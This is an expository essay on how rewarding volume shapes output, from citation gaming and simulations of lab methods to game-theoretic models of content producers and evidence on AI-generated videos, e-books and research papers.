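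International collaboration normally raises inwardness, because a joint Italian and French paper counts as domestic for both countries, but it seems not to explain Italy's rise. Italy had one of the lowest rates of collaboration in the group, and that rate didn't jump. A shift to narrower, more national subjects also seems unlikely, because most fields would have had to make it at once, in only one country. Baccini and colleagues conclude that authors were citing themselves more and trading citations with other Italians. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* also finds that Italy was the only one of these countries to depart from the trend, starting in 2010.

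The increase appears to start slightly before the rules took effect in 2011. This is less of a problem than the timing of Australia's decline, because a paper from 2009 can still be cited in 2013, so a change in citing habits also raises the figures for papers published a few years earlier. The evidence for citation trading is weaker. It comes from ruling out other explanations, not from finding anyone who traded, and ordinary self-citation could explain at least part of the rise.

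### Poor methods can spread without gaming

Rewarding volume could change research even if every scientist ignored the reward and nobody cheated or noticed the change. Smaldino and McElreath argue that laboratories with quick, careless methods publish more, so their students get more of the jobs and take those methods with them. Good scientists who work slowly have fewer students who go on to research jobs.

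They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 labs. Each lab has a power, the chance that it detects a real effect, and an effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

chance of starting a study in one time step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

The table compares a careful lab with a careless one, assuming that one in ten new hypotheses is true and that labs can publish new findings only if they are positive. Both labs have a statistical power of 0.8.

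| Per 100 time steps | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |

The careless lab publishes 8.7 times as many papers as the careful lab but starts only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains a small part of the gap. Most of the difference comes from the careless lab's false-positive rate of 67 percent, compared with 5 percent for the careful lab, because false positives make failed studies publishable.

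In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one lab closes after each step and a successful one founds a new lab with nearly the same methods. When they let the labs' effort vary in this way, it declined and false findings multiplied. Having labs repeat one another's studies slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were repeats and a failed repeat penalized the original lab by 100 times the reward it had received for the finding.

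In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's simulation from its written description, with a programmer who had not seen the original code. They found an error in that code that had prevented labs from changing how often they repeated earlier work. In the corrected version, nearly all studies were repeats for a while because repeats were easy to publish. Effort fell during this phase because labs that took less care over each repeat could publish more of them. Eventually careless new research brought greater rewards and took over. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction to their paper and kept their conclusion. The rebuilt simulation shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it does not test whether those assumptions describe real science.

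The careless lab's advantage depends largely on the rule that negative results go unpublished. If journals accepted every result and committees valued them all equally, the lab would have only its 1.6-fold advantage in speed. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* defends the rule as reasonable for most of science, but notes that more journals now accept some studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. These papers report negative results much more often than others do.

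The argument also depends on employers favouring long publication lists. New biologists at CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications when hired in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This increase is consistent with such a preference, but unsuccessful candidates' lists may have grown just as fast, in which case the increase would not be evidence that committees chose the people with the most papers.

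Smaldino and McElreath's own evidence on methods comes from 44 reviews of studies published in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. The lack of improvement suggests that advice alone doesn't change methods, but it is weaker evidence for selection. If the pressure to publish was growing, the chance should have fallen, unless it was already about as low as journals would accept. Habit and the cost of recruiting more participants could equally explain why it stayed the same.

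The simulation also doesn't show how quickly methods would get worse. It replaced one lab per step for a million steps, enough to replace the entire community 10,000 times. If real labs lasted 30 years, that would take 300,000 years. Real methods could get worse faster than this, because scientists can copy a successful rival much faster than they can train a successor, or more slowly, because scientists can respond to criticism and the simulated labs cannot. The model supports a claim only about the direction of change, which is that careless methods have an advantage where volume is what counts and carelessness is hard to see.

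### More papers, more authors

The number of papers is certainly growing. In *The strain on scientific publishing*, published in 2024, Hanson and colleagues found that the main databases indexed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of scientists grew much more slowly. Individual publication lists can grow even faster than the literature, because teams have become larger:

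total papers = number of authors × average papers per author / average authors per paper

Four researchers who each write one paper a year alone can list one paper each. If they help one another and put all four names on every paper, each can list four, although the group still produces only four. Such sharing could partly explain the longer lists of the new French biologists. Smaldino and McElreath name collaboration as one reason for the growth in papers. The sharing may be honest, since a statistician can contribute to many studies, or researchers may be listing one another as a favour without having contributed.

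According to Ioannidis, Collins and Baas, the number of researchers outside physics who published more than 60 full papers in a year rose from 387 in 2016 to 1,266 in 2022. Physics is a special case because papers from its largest experiments each list thousands of authors. Few people could write more than one paper every six days alone. Many of these researchers presumably lead large groups or supply data to many teams, and some may have bought or traded authorship.

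The number of researchers publishing more than 60 papers a year could triple without a threefold rise in pressure to publish. If every researcher's output grew by half, everyone who used to publish more than 40 papers a year would now publish more than 60. Many more people publish 40 than 60, so the number above 60 would rise sharply. Faster equipment and better software could produce that growth in output without any change in incentives, and language models that help with writing may now be adding to it.

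Evaluation does not always make individual researchers more productive. Vassallo and co-authors studied the United Kingdom's 2014 research assessment, which influences how much core funding each university gets. They compared British universities with a weighted combination of universities that did not face the assessment, and found no significant effect on output per author. The assessment asked for at most four pieces of work from each researcher, so it gave little reward for producing more than four.

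## A model of producers who compete on quantity

Because an extra item often takes traffic from other producers, the best amount for one producer to publish depends on how much the others publish. Yao and colleagues model this as a game, which they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described firms that compete by choosing how much to make.

Each producer in the model has a fixed subject and a fixed level of quality, and chooses only how often to publish. There are n producers and m users, and each user has one unit of traffic to give. Producer i publishes x_i items per period at a total cost of c_i(x_i). The number w_ij, between 0 and 1, is how much user j likes producer i's items, and β_j is how precisely the platform matches user j to the items that user likes. Producer i's payoff is

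u_i = Σ_j [ x_i · e^(β_j w_ij) / Σ_k x_k · e^(β_j w_kj) ] − c_i(x_i)

The outer sum runs over users and the inner one over producers. The fraction is producer i's share of user j's traffic. The split works like a lottery in which every item is a ticket, and tickets for items the user likes carry more weight. When β is zero, all tickets weigh the same, so a producer's share of traffic equals its share of items, as in a feed that shows the newest posts first.

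A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no producer can gain by changing only their own choice. Yao and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one if each further item costs a producer at least as much as the one before. Producers can reach it without calculating it, by using any of several simple trial-and-error methods, even if they see only their own results.

### Why precise matching lowers output

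Suppose 1,000 users all like producer A's items fully (w = 1) and producer B's half as much (w = 0.5). Each item costs either producer 10 to make, and each unit of traffic is worth 1. Solving the game at three levels of precision gives these results.

| Weight of one A item against one B item | Items from each producer | A's share of traffic | Average liking of what users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 50% | 0.75 |
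| 9 to 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 99 to 1 | 1 | 99% | 0.995 |

As matching gets more precise, users see more of what they like and both producers publish less. A already has nearly all the traffic, so another item from A mostly competes with A's own items. Another item from B has too little weight to attract much traffic. When β is zero, volume is the only way to gain traffic, so both producers publish heavily.

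Yao and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tastes, once β is above some threshold. They also simulated 200 producers and 1,000 users with varied tastes, basing some of the simulations on real film ratings, and total output again fell as matching became more precise. They regard the fall as a drawback, because users who have seen everything need new items. In the simulations, looser matching raised a combined score for user satisfaction and output by more than 20 percent. But that score counts every extra item as a benefit, so it can't show whether users would want them.

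Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) model producers who choose what to make instead of how much. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, they find that loose matching pushes producers towards items with broad appeal, while precise matching leads them to specialise. If a platform loosens its matching to get more items, those items may therefore be more alike.

### When items cost a hundredth as much

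The model becomes easy to solve when the n producers are equal, all items are equally attractive and each costs c. If everyone together publishes X items, producer i earns m·x_i/X − c·x_i. One more item brings in about m(X − x_i)/X², and it is worth publishing until that gain falls to c. Since the producers are equal, X is n times x, which gives

x = m(n − 1) / (n²c)

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of games in which players spend resources to win a prize, gives the same formula. Each producer spends c·x, or m(n − 1)/n², and keeps a profit of m/n². Neither amount depends on c.

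| With n = 10 and m = 1,000 | Cost per item 10 | Cost per item 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Items per producer | 9 | 900 |
| Items in total | 90 | 9,000 |
| Traffic per producer | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic per item | 11.1 | 0.11 |
| Profit per producer | 10 | 10 |

A hundredfold fall in the cost per item thus leaves producers as well off as before. They still spend 90 each, but on 900 items instead of 9, and each item gets a hundredth as much traffic.

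All ten producers would do better if they agreed to publish one item each, since each would get 100 units of traffic at a cost of 0.1. But if nine of them kept to that agreement, the tenth could publish 291 items, take 97 percent of the traffic and make a profit of about 941. Publishing one item is safe only if something stops the others from publishing more.

The result is very different if only one producer's costs fall. When two producers' items are equally attractive and both have costs of 10, each publishes 25 items and gets half the traffic. If one producer's cost drops to 0.1, that producer publishes 98 items and takes 99 percent of the traffic, while the other cuts back to about one item. Even if the low-cost producer's items are half as attractive, that producer takes 98 percent. The high-cost producer's items would have to be 100 times as attractive as the other's to win half the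 traffic.

Total output only doubles in this case, from 50 items to 99, because the low-cost producer soon has little left to win. If both producers' costs fall to 0.1, they publish 5,000 items between them. In the model, very high output comes from low-cost producers competing with one another.

It also takes very few cheap producers to drive an expensive one out. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, show that high-cost players stop taking part once the number of low-cost players exceeds

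high cost / (high cost − low cost)

With costs of 10 and 0.1 this is 1.01, so two low-cost producers are enough. A high-cost producer facing ten of them would have to make items more than 90 times as attractive for publishing to be worthwhile. That ratio is implausible if everyone has the same tastes, but much more plausible for a small group of users who care about one subject or author. With precise matching, such a group can support a high-cost producer.

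Precise matching can also increase output when producers' costs are unequal, which is why the proof by Yao and colleagues needs a threshold. If the platform gives the higher-cost producer's items 100 times the weight, the two producers share the traffic equally and compete hard for it. The higher-cost producer publishes 25 items and the lower-cost one publishes 2,500. Total output falls again only if matching becomes even more precise.

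If items cost nothing to produce, the model has no equilibrium, since producers always gain by publishing one more. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving every creator who uses AI a fixed amount of free content. That amount depends on how much human work exists for the AI to learn from. In the equilibrium the paper identifies, the creators with the highest costs switch to AI. When there are many creators relative to the available traffic, all but the few most efficient switch. In simulations, better AI reduced the total output of human creators but raised the average output of those who remained.

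### Choosing between more and better

Yao and colleagues leave varying quality to future work, but a simple extension of the equal-producer case shows what it could change. Suppose an item of quality q costs a + b·q², where a is the fixed cost of making an item and b sets how fast the cost rises with quality. Suppose also that an item of quality 2 draws as much traffic as two items of quality 1. Producers then choose the quality that brings the most traffic per unit of spending, q = √(a/b). As before, each of the ten producers spends 90.

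| What becomes 100 times cheaper | a | b | Quality per item | Items per producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Making an item at all | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 | 900 |
| Making it good | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 900 |

Easier production therefore does not always lower quality. Quality falls when a basic item takes less effort to produce but improving it takes as much as before, as when software drafts an article in seconds but a person still has to check the facts. If the effort for both falls a hundredfold, producers publish a hundred times as many items of the same quality. How producers divide their effort between quantity and quality also depends on how strongly the ranking responds to quality. If an item of quality 2 drew more traffic than two items of quality 1, producers would make fewer, better items.

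In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) reach a related result for creators who make one item each and earn in proportion to its quality. Whether a creator takes part depends on how much it costs them to make something barely better than worthless, not on how much it would cost them to make something excellent.

### Rankings that learn slowly

So far, quality has affected traffic immediately. A platform that recommends producers by their record has to learn which ones are good. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) show that if the platform learns too slowly, producers can lose their incentive to make good content. In their model, the platform recommends one producer in each round before it has seen the new items. Its algorithm, Hedge, favours producers whose past items have higher total quality.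 A learning rate, η, sets how much each unit of past quality counts.

In one example, a producer pays q² to make an item of quality q and values each round's income at 90 percent of the previous round's. One unit of quality today raises the chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most η. That is worth at most η × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 9η, over all later rounds. An item of quality q therefore brings in at most 9ηq and costs q², so q can't be higher than 9η. Standard versions of the algorithm lower η over time, roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. If η falls at exactly that rate, quality can be at most 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million.

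Engineers have good reason to lower the learning rate, because a lower rate stops a few lucky or unlucky results from changing the ranking. They usually judge ranking algorithms by comparing them with always choosing the best single producer, so an algorithm can do very well even when every producer is bad.

The paper's remedy, PunishHedge, permanently stops recommending any producer who publishes an item below a set quality threshold. For this to work, producers must prefer meeting the threshold to being removed. With ten producers, staying in gives each a one-in-ten chance of the next recommendation, worth 0.09 today. An item of quality 0.3 costs 0.09 to produce, so the threshold can be just under 0.3. All producers then publish at the threshold in every round but the last. With 1,000 producers, the highest workable threshold is about 0.03, because each producer has little traffic to lose.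 A more elaborate version avoids this problem by setting a separate standard for each producer and having them serve different users.

PunishHedge also requires data on the quality of every item, including those nobody was shown, and the threat of a ban is weak if a banned producer can return under a new name. The original problem is probably smaller on platforms that judge items mostly one by one, as Hacker News does and YouTube says it does.

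### More attempts, more hits

Large volumes of work can benefit users even if average quality falls, because people mostly want the best items. Suppose quality varies by luck and follows a bell curve. The best of 90 items is then on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 9,000 is about 3.8 above it. If making 9,000 items instead of 90 lowers the mean by one standard deviation, the best item is still about 2.8 standard deviations above the original mean, which is better than before.

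But users still have to find the best item, and with 1,000 views they can try at most 1,000 of the 9,000. The best of 1,000 random items is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.2 after subtracting the fall in average quality, which is worse than the 2.5 users had when they could try everything. So extra attempts help users only if the ranking can identify promising items without first showing every item to users.

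Producers can make it harder for a ranking system to pick out good videos. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a platform that tests new videos on a limited number of trial viewers and promotes the ones that do well to a top pool. In its toy model, the amount of new content triples, and producers mass-produce all the added videos just well enough to pass the test. Good videos then make up only about 7 percent of the top pool.

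The reward scheme also affects how good the best item is. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, three identical creators compete for a prize. The best item has an average quality of 0.45 if the top two split the prize equally and 0.6 if the winner takes it all. Average quality across all items is one-third under both rules. Rewarding only the best item makes creators take bigger risks with their effort, which suits an audience that pays attention only to the best item.

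Practice is another argument for volume. A novelist who writes ten books will probably write the tenth more easily than the first. In the extension above, that means a lower b and therefore better books. But producers improve this way only if they do the work themselves and learn from the results. Someone who has software write 900 stories and reads none of them gets very little practice at writing.

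### Attention that grows or shrinks

The basic model fixes total traffic at m, but producers publish more if new items attract new traffic. Corchón's survey covers contests in which the prize grows with the players' efforts. Here the prize is traffic, and if each item adds a to the total, c − a replaces c in the formula for output. With a at 0.05, output hardly changes when items cost 10, but it doubles from 900 to 1,800 items per producer when they cost 0.1. Each producer's profit is still 10, because producers spend everything they gain from the extra traffic on making more items. If a exceeds c, output has no limit.

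Producers can gain from lower costs if traffic grows more slowly than content. In simulations of the human-and-AI model by Yao and colleagues, traffic grows with the 0.1 power of human-made content, so doubling that content brings 7 percent more traffic. Under this assumption and without the AI competitors, a hundredfold fall in cost raises output 167-fold and profit by 67 percent.

Attention can also shrink. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, model advertisers who each decide whether to send one message, and a reader who decides how many to open. Cheaper postage brings in senders with less to offer, so the reader may expect less from each message and open fewer. They report that 46 percent of bulk mail in the United States went to landfill or recycling unopened. In the Cournot model, halving total traffic would halve both output and profit. At a cost of 0.1 per item,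 each producer would then publish 450 items, still fifty times as many as at a cost of 10, and make a profit of 5.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models how users lose too. Cheaper AI production lowers prices, but it reduces total welfare if clutter does enough harm.

People may also stop looking for good items. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, find that good work always disappears when choosing carefully costs a viewer more than

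items watched × share of items left unwatched × extra benefit of a good item

If viewers watch 10 of 20 items and a good item is worth 1 more than a bad one, careful choice is worth 5. If they watch 10 of 2,000, it is worth almost 10. By this formula, adding items makes careful choice more valuable and does not by itself cause a collapse. The danger is that searching 2,000 items takes much more effort than searching 20, or that bad items become so polished that viewers can't easily tell them from good ones.

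### Tired audiences and quality floors

The model also assumes that a producer's hundredth item of the week is as attractive as the first, so producers have no reputation to lose. *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?* (2025) argues that producers are discouraged from posting too often because it lowers quality and tires followers, though the paper presents this as plausible and does not measure it. Suppose this fatigue means that a producer's pull grows only with the square root of the number of items. Output then halves, to 4.5 items at a cost of 10 per item and 450 at a cost of 0.1, and profit rises from 10 to 55. Competition is less wasteful, but a hundredfold fall in cost still brings a hundredfold rise in output. Only stronger fatigue would limit output. For example, if followers leave altogether after ten posts a day, an eleventh isn't worth publishing even when it is free to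 make.

A quality floor, below which items get no traffic, reduces output most when quality is expensive. In the example where only the bare item became cheaper, ten producers each published 900 items at quality 0.1. A floor of 0.5 raises the cost of an item to 1.30 and cuts each producer's output to 69. But if quality has also become cheaper, producers already choose quality 1, so the floor has no effect.

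Platforms may have their own reasons to set a floor. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) work out the most profitable ranking for a platform funded by advertising. It gives no attention to creators whose ability is below a cut-off, and a substantial amount to those just above it. However, each creator in their model makes only one item, so creators can't get around the cut-off by publishing more.

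### Costs that rise with output

The calculations above assume that the 900th item costs as much as the first. This is usually wrong for people, who run out of time and energy. In their simulations, Yao and colleagues make total cost rise with the 1.5 power of output. Under that assumption, a hundredfold fall in costs raises output about 22-fold, and profit still doesn't change.

Even this curve is much too flat to fit the small video creators in the Asian platform's experiment. Under the model, 3.7 times the exposure should have led them to publish about 2.4 times as many videos, but they published only 5.87 percent more. To match that response, costs would have to rise with roughly the 23rd power of output, though the curve is probably less steep for creators who know about a boost and have time to react. Most small creators have limited time to make videos, a constraint that doesn't apply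 to a program that can write and upload the next item as easily as the last.

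## What happens when AI makes another item almost free

In the Cournot model, when items become much cheaper to make, competing producers publish many more of them and each one gets less attention. AI tools have cut the marginal cost of a short video, a novel and the text of a research paper within a few years, which provides a test of this prediction. Output of all three has grown, and the added items usually attract less attention than the rest. Producers' gains from the added items vary much more.

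### AI videos on Kuaishou

The most detailed evidence on video comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*. They studied the Local Life channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform is evidently Kuaishou, where four of the researchers work. It gave the channel its own AI video tool in early 2024. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35 percent of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI videos made up about 30 percent of uploads.

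Creators who adopted the tool were already uploading four times as many videos as those who didn't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Shi and colleagues therefore paired each creator who first used the tool between 18 and 30 March 2025 with one who never used it. The two creators in each pair had the same city, content category and brand tier, and similar numbers of followers, uploads, plays and hours watched. The researchers compared the results of these 2,497 pairs for April and May.

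The adopters typically uploaded four more videos than their partners over the two months. The increase was about 74 percent in a regression that also adjusts for remaining differences. Total views were about equal in the two groups, so the adopters' videos drew roughly 40 percent fewer views on average. All of the extra videos were AI videos. The adopters made fewer videos without AI than their partners did, but those videos still brought in a substantial part of the adopters' views.

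A creator who switched to AI without uploading more would probably have lost views, so volume was rewarded in that it made up for weaker videos, but it did not bring adopters a larger audience than their partners had. Adopters may still have benefited if they got the same number of views for less work, but Shi and colleagues did not measure working time.

Comparing typical creators can also miss rare hits. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI video about a heartbroken ginger cat that drew 186.5 million views. TikTok's reward programme is open to creators with at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, which gives people a reason to make many cheap videos even if most fail.

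Viewers liked the AI videos less. Shi and colleagues compared 47,288 pairs of viewings, one of an AI video and one of a human-made video, matched on the viewer's habits, the creator's record, the upload date and the time of day. Viewers of AI videos were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch for seven seconds (or to the end of a shorter video) and 2.7 points less likely to finish. AI videos on the channel were generally shorter, which should have made them easier to finish.

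### What matching can and cannot show

Matching removes only the differences that the researchers recorded, not others such as a plan to post more that spring. A restaurant owner with a new branch to promote might try the AI tool because of such a plan, and would have uploaded more videos even without the tool.

The adopters were already speeding up before the comparison began, which gives some reason for concern. Over the previous 60 days, they averaged 8.6 uploads and their partners 8.4, but in the last 14 of those days they averaged 7.2 and their partners 6.0. If that 14-day gap had persisted, it would have added about five videos over two months, slightly more than the difference of four that the study found. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the five comes from averages and the four from a median, and the regression adjusts for earlier uploads.

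Shi and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole increase. It would need to account for about a quarter of the remaining variation in both adoption and output, while the strongest factor they recorded accounts for less than 5 percent of either. The tool therefore probably had some effect, though a hidden factor such as a plan to post more could be unusually strong.

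Matching also limits which adopters the result describes. The pairs cover less than a quarter of the 10,763 adopters, and the matched adopters had previously uploaded about a third as many videos as adopters overall. Matching seems to have excluded the heaviest uploaders, who are most likely to flood a channel, because they had no comparable partner.

The labels are imperfect too, because they identify only videos made with the platform's own tool. A commercial detector flagged 24 percent of a sample of unlabelled videos, but it missed 31 percent of the labelled ones. The share of unlabelled videos made with AI could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a mistake, to about 35 percent, if none was. Any AI videos counted as human-made would make the two groups look more alike, so viewers' preference for human-made videos may be stronger than measured.

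### How Kuaishou's ranking responded

The ranking gave AI videos much less exposure. In a regression on 178,854 matched pairs of videos, an AI video's exposure over 31 days was about a sixth of its partner's. The typical AI video also reached 90 percent of its total exposure two days sooner.

Over the full year, the median exposure of new AI videos tended to fall a few days after the number of AI uploads rose. When more AI videos were competing, a larger share of the new ones had ten showings or fewer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds back AI videos as their supply grows. But their test shows only that the number of uploads helps predict exposure, and simple crowding, as in the Cournot model, could produce the same pattern.

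Crowding doesn't explain everything. Growth in human-made uploads had no detectable effect on the exposure of new human-made videos. For a given supply, AI videos got more exposure relative to human-made ones when viewers liked them relatively more, so the ranking seems to respond to what viewers do. How strongly it responds depends on its design. AI videos took up about two percentage points less of the feed when the ranking used the whole audience's reactions than when it used each viewer's own.

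The ranking cancelled much of the channel's overall gain from volume. As the supply of AI videos grew, AI creators' total engagement rose much less than other creators' did as the supply of human-made videos grew. Viewers watched about as much of each video as before.

### When there are too many videos to test

A ranking system can hold back weak videos only if it can identify them. *After One-Click Video*, written by people who make videos commercially, argues that this becomes impossible once there is too little attention available to test all the uploads. Their team once needed five days to make a five-minute science video with animated graphics. With AI, the team makes three to five a day, or twenty if nobody checks the content.

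As they describe it from their own experience, trial viewing runs in several rounds, each with a larger pool of viewers than the last. If a platform can spend εX trial views a day on N new videos, and each view yields c bits of information about quality on average, then

information per video ≤ c × εX / N

When N grows a hundredfold and viewers' time does not, each video gets a hundredth as much testing. Suppose half of viewers finish an ordinary video and 60 percent finish a good one. With 100 trial viewers, the standard error of the finishing rate is 5 points, so the good video usually stands out. With ten, it is 16 points, and luck matters more than quality. If untested videos now take up a tenth of the feed, giving each one 100 trial viewers would fill the whole feed once uploads grew tenfold.

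The paper's toy model, with pools of 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, gives the following results. All its parameters are illustrative, so the results are not measurements or forecasts for any platform.

| New uploads compared with the baseline | Good videos as a share of the top pool |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 times | Almost all |
| 10 times | About 12% |
| 100 times | About 0.1% |

The table assumes that all the added videos are mediocre. Even if good videos multiply as fast as the rest, they make up only about 10 percent of the top pool at 100 times the baseline. Halving or doubling one parameter at a time puts the point where good videos lose their majority between about three and forty times the baseline.

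The paper also blames dilution, which is less convincing. In its example, a trial passes 90 percent of good videos and 10 percent of mediocre ones. When 5 percent of uploads are good, about a third of those that pass are good. When 0.05 percent are good, less than half a percent of those that pass are. But the example has only one round. If the surviving videos in the second case go through three more independent rounds of the same accuracy, about 77 percent of those left are good. The later rounds add little viewing because the first has already removed about nine-tenths of the videos. Trial viewing therefore fails when the first round is too small to be accurate, or when producers design videos to pass every round without being good.

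Kuaishou is not yet a test of this argument. With AI videos at 30 percent of uploads, the channel probably had at most 1.4 times as many videos as it would have had without them, and trial viewing still works at that level even in the toy model. A real platform can also use a creator's record to decide which videos get a longer trial.

### Three times as many new books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books in Amazon's Kindle store rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Monthly releases of travel books peaked at nine times their 2022 high, while releases of education books did not increase.

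Some of the growth in book releases came too early for AI to explain. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts releases at 80,000 to 100,000 a month until mid-2021 and about 120,000 by late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. After that, the growth closely follows the use of AI. Reimers and Waldfogel ran a detector on previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in almost none from before 2023 but in more than 60 percent by late 2025. That is close to the share expected if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022.

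Books with AI text had about 61 percent fewer ratings, the study's measure of readership, than other books in the same category and month. Much of this gap exists because inexperienced authors and those with few readers were more likely to use AI. When books by the same author are compared, only a little over a third of the gap remains. The gap also narrowed every year from 2023 to 2025.

Some of the added books are worth having. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily one book replaces another, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. They compare all new books with only those that contain no AI text. This raises the estimated benefit because it assumes that authors who used AI would otherwise have written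 none of these books, and that searching through many more titles takes readers no extra effort.

The gain came from the middle of the market. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new titles each month had about as many readers as before, but those ranked below 600 had many more. The extra attempts produced more decent books. Authors who had debuted before 2023 kept publishing, and their output rose from 2024.

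### What the extra books earn

More titles do not necessarily bring authors more income, particularly on Kindle Unlimited, where they are paid from a shared fund. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched daily sales to the full text of 14,419 e-books, nearly all self-published genre fiction, released from January 2023 to March 2026. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of these titles that sold grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

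These figures greatly overstate how crowded the market became. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so the catalogue starts with one quarter's releases and ends with thirteen quarters' worth. It would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Revenue would have grown more slowly than the number of selling titles, because books tend to sell best around their launch.

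Chakrabarty and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, using each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre AI reached latest and least. This pattern fits the prediction that AI books take income from other books. But it is only an association across eight genres, and readers' tastes could have shifted towards fantasy for other reasons.

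Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11.3 percent of the revenue. On average, each earned about half as much as a book with no AI text, so an author would need about two to earn the same amount. The gap in sales was smaller in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited, perhaps because subscribers risk no money on an unknown author.

Most authors did not respond to AI by publishing more. Of 824 author names, 311 released more books a month in the year after their first book with substantial AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that 287 of the 385 who released a second such book increased their output, but counting only people who published again makes an increase more likely.

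A few people did publish in bulk. Someone using the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per title. But the books were cheap, and a hit can earn far more. The highest-earning author name in the study had only eight AI titles, which brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's share.

### Research papers and a misleading starting month

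Researchers have a reason to use AI to produce more papers, because committees count them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. They assumed that authors adopted AI in the month when a detector first flagged one of their abstracts. Adopters' output then rose by 36 to 60 percent, depending on the archive, compared with that of similar authors whom the detector never flagged.

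Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper can create an apparent rise in output where none exists. The month before the first flagged paper contains none, and authors tend to post less in such months, so the ordinary months that follow look productive by comparison. If the detector flags each paper with probability p and output varies at random around a steady average, expected output in the month before is 1 − p times the average. Output then seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), a 43 percent increase when p is 0.3.

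Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on real papers with flags unrelated to AI and found rises of similar size. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tried other methods.

| Method | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector, original study | 36% to 60% |
| AI detector, repeated by Renault and colleagues | 43% |
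| Flagging abstracts with the word "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Flagging 10% to 30% of papers at random | 17% to 55% |
| AI detector, on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |
| AI detector, beyond the rise from equally frequent random flags | 13% to 20% |
| Authors flagged in 2023, early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% to 25% |
| AI detector, with later adopters in the comparison group | 7% |

The last three rows give the best estimates. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 has no control group, so it includes anything else that raised output. The 7 percent figure is deliberately conservative, because some authors in the comparison group start using AI. None of the methods shows whether AI made authors more productive or whether authors with more to write were more likely to adopt it, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase. An increase of 7 to 25 percent is much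 better supported than the original estimates, though it dates from when AI models were far weaker than they are now.

Some of the added papers may be good research that language barriers had held back. In the original study, output rose by 43 to 89 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46 percent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But the dating problem is worse for authors whose papers the detector flags more often, so it could also explain part of this difference.

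### A journal that rejects the extra papers

A preprint adds to a researcher's output as soon as it is posted, but a journal article needs an editor's approval first. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* were 42 percent higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than over the same months two years earlier, according to *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). AI-written submissions account for nearly all of the increase. Submissions with little or no AI text fell, so AI-written papers also replaced some human-written ones.

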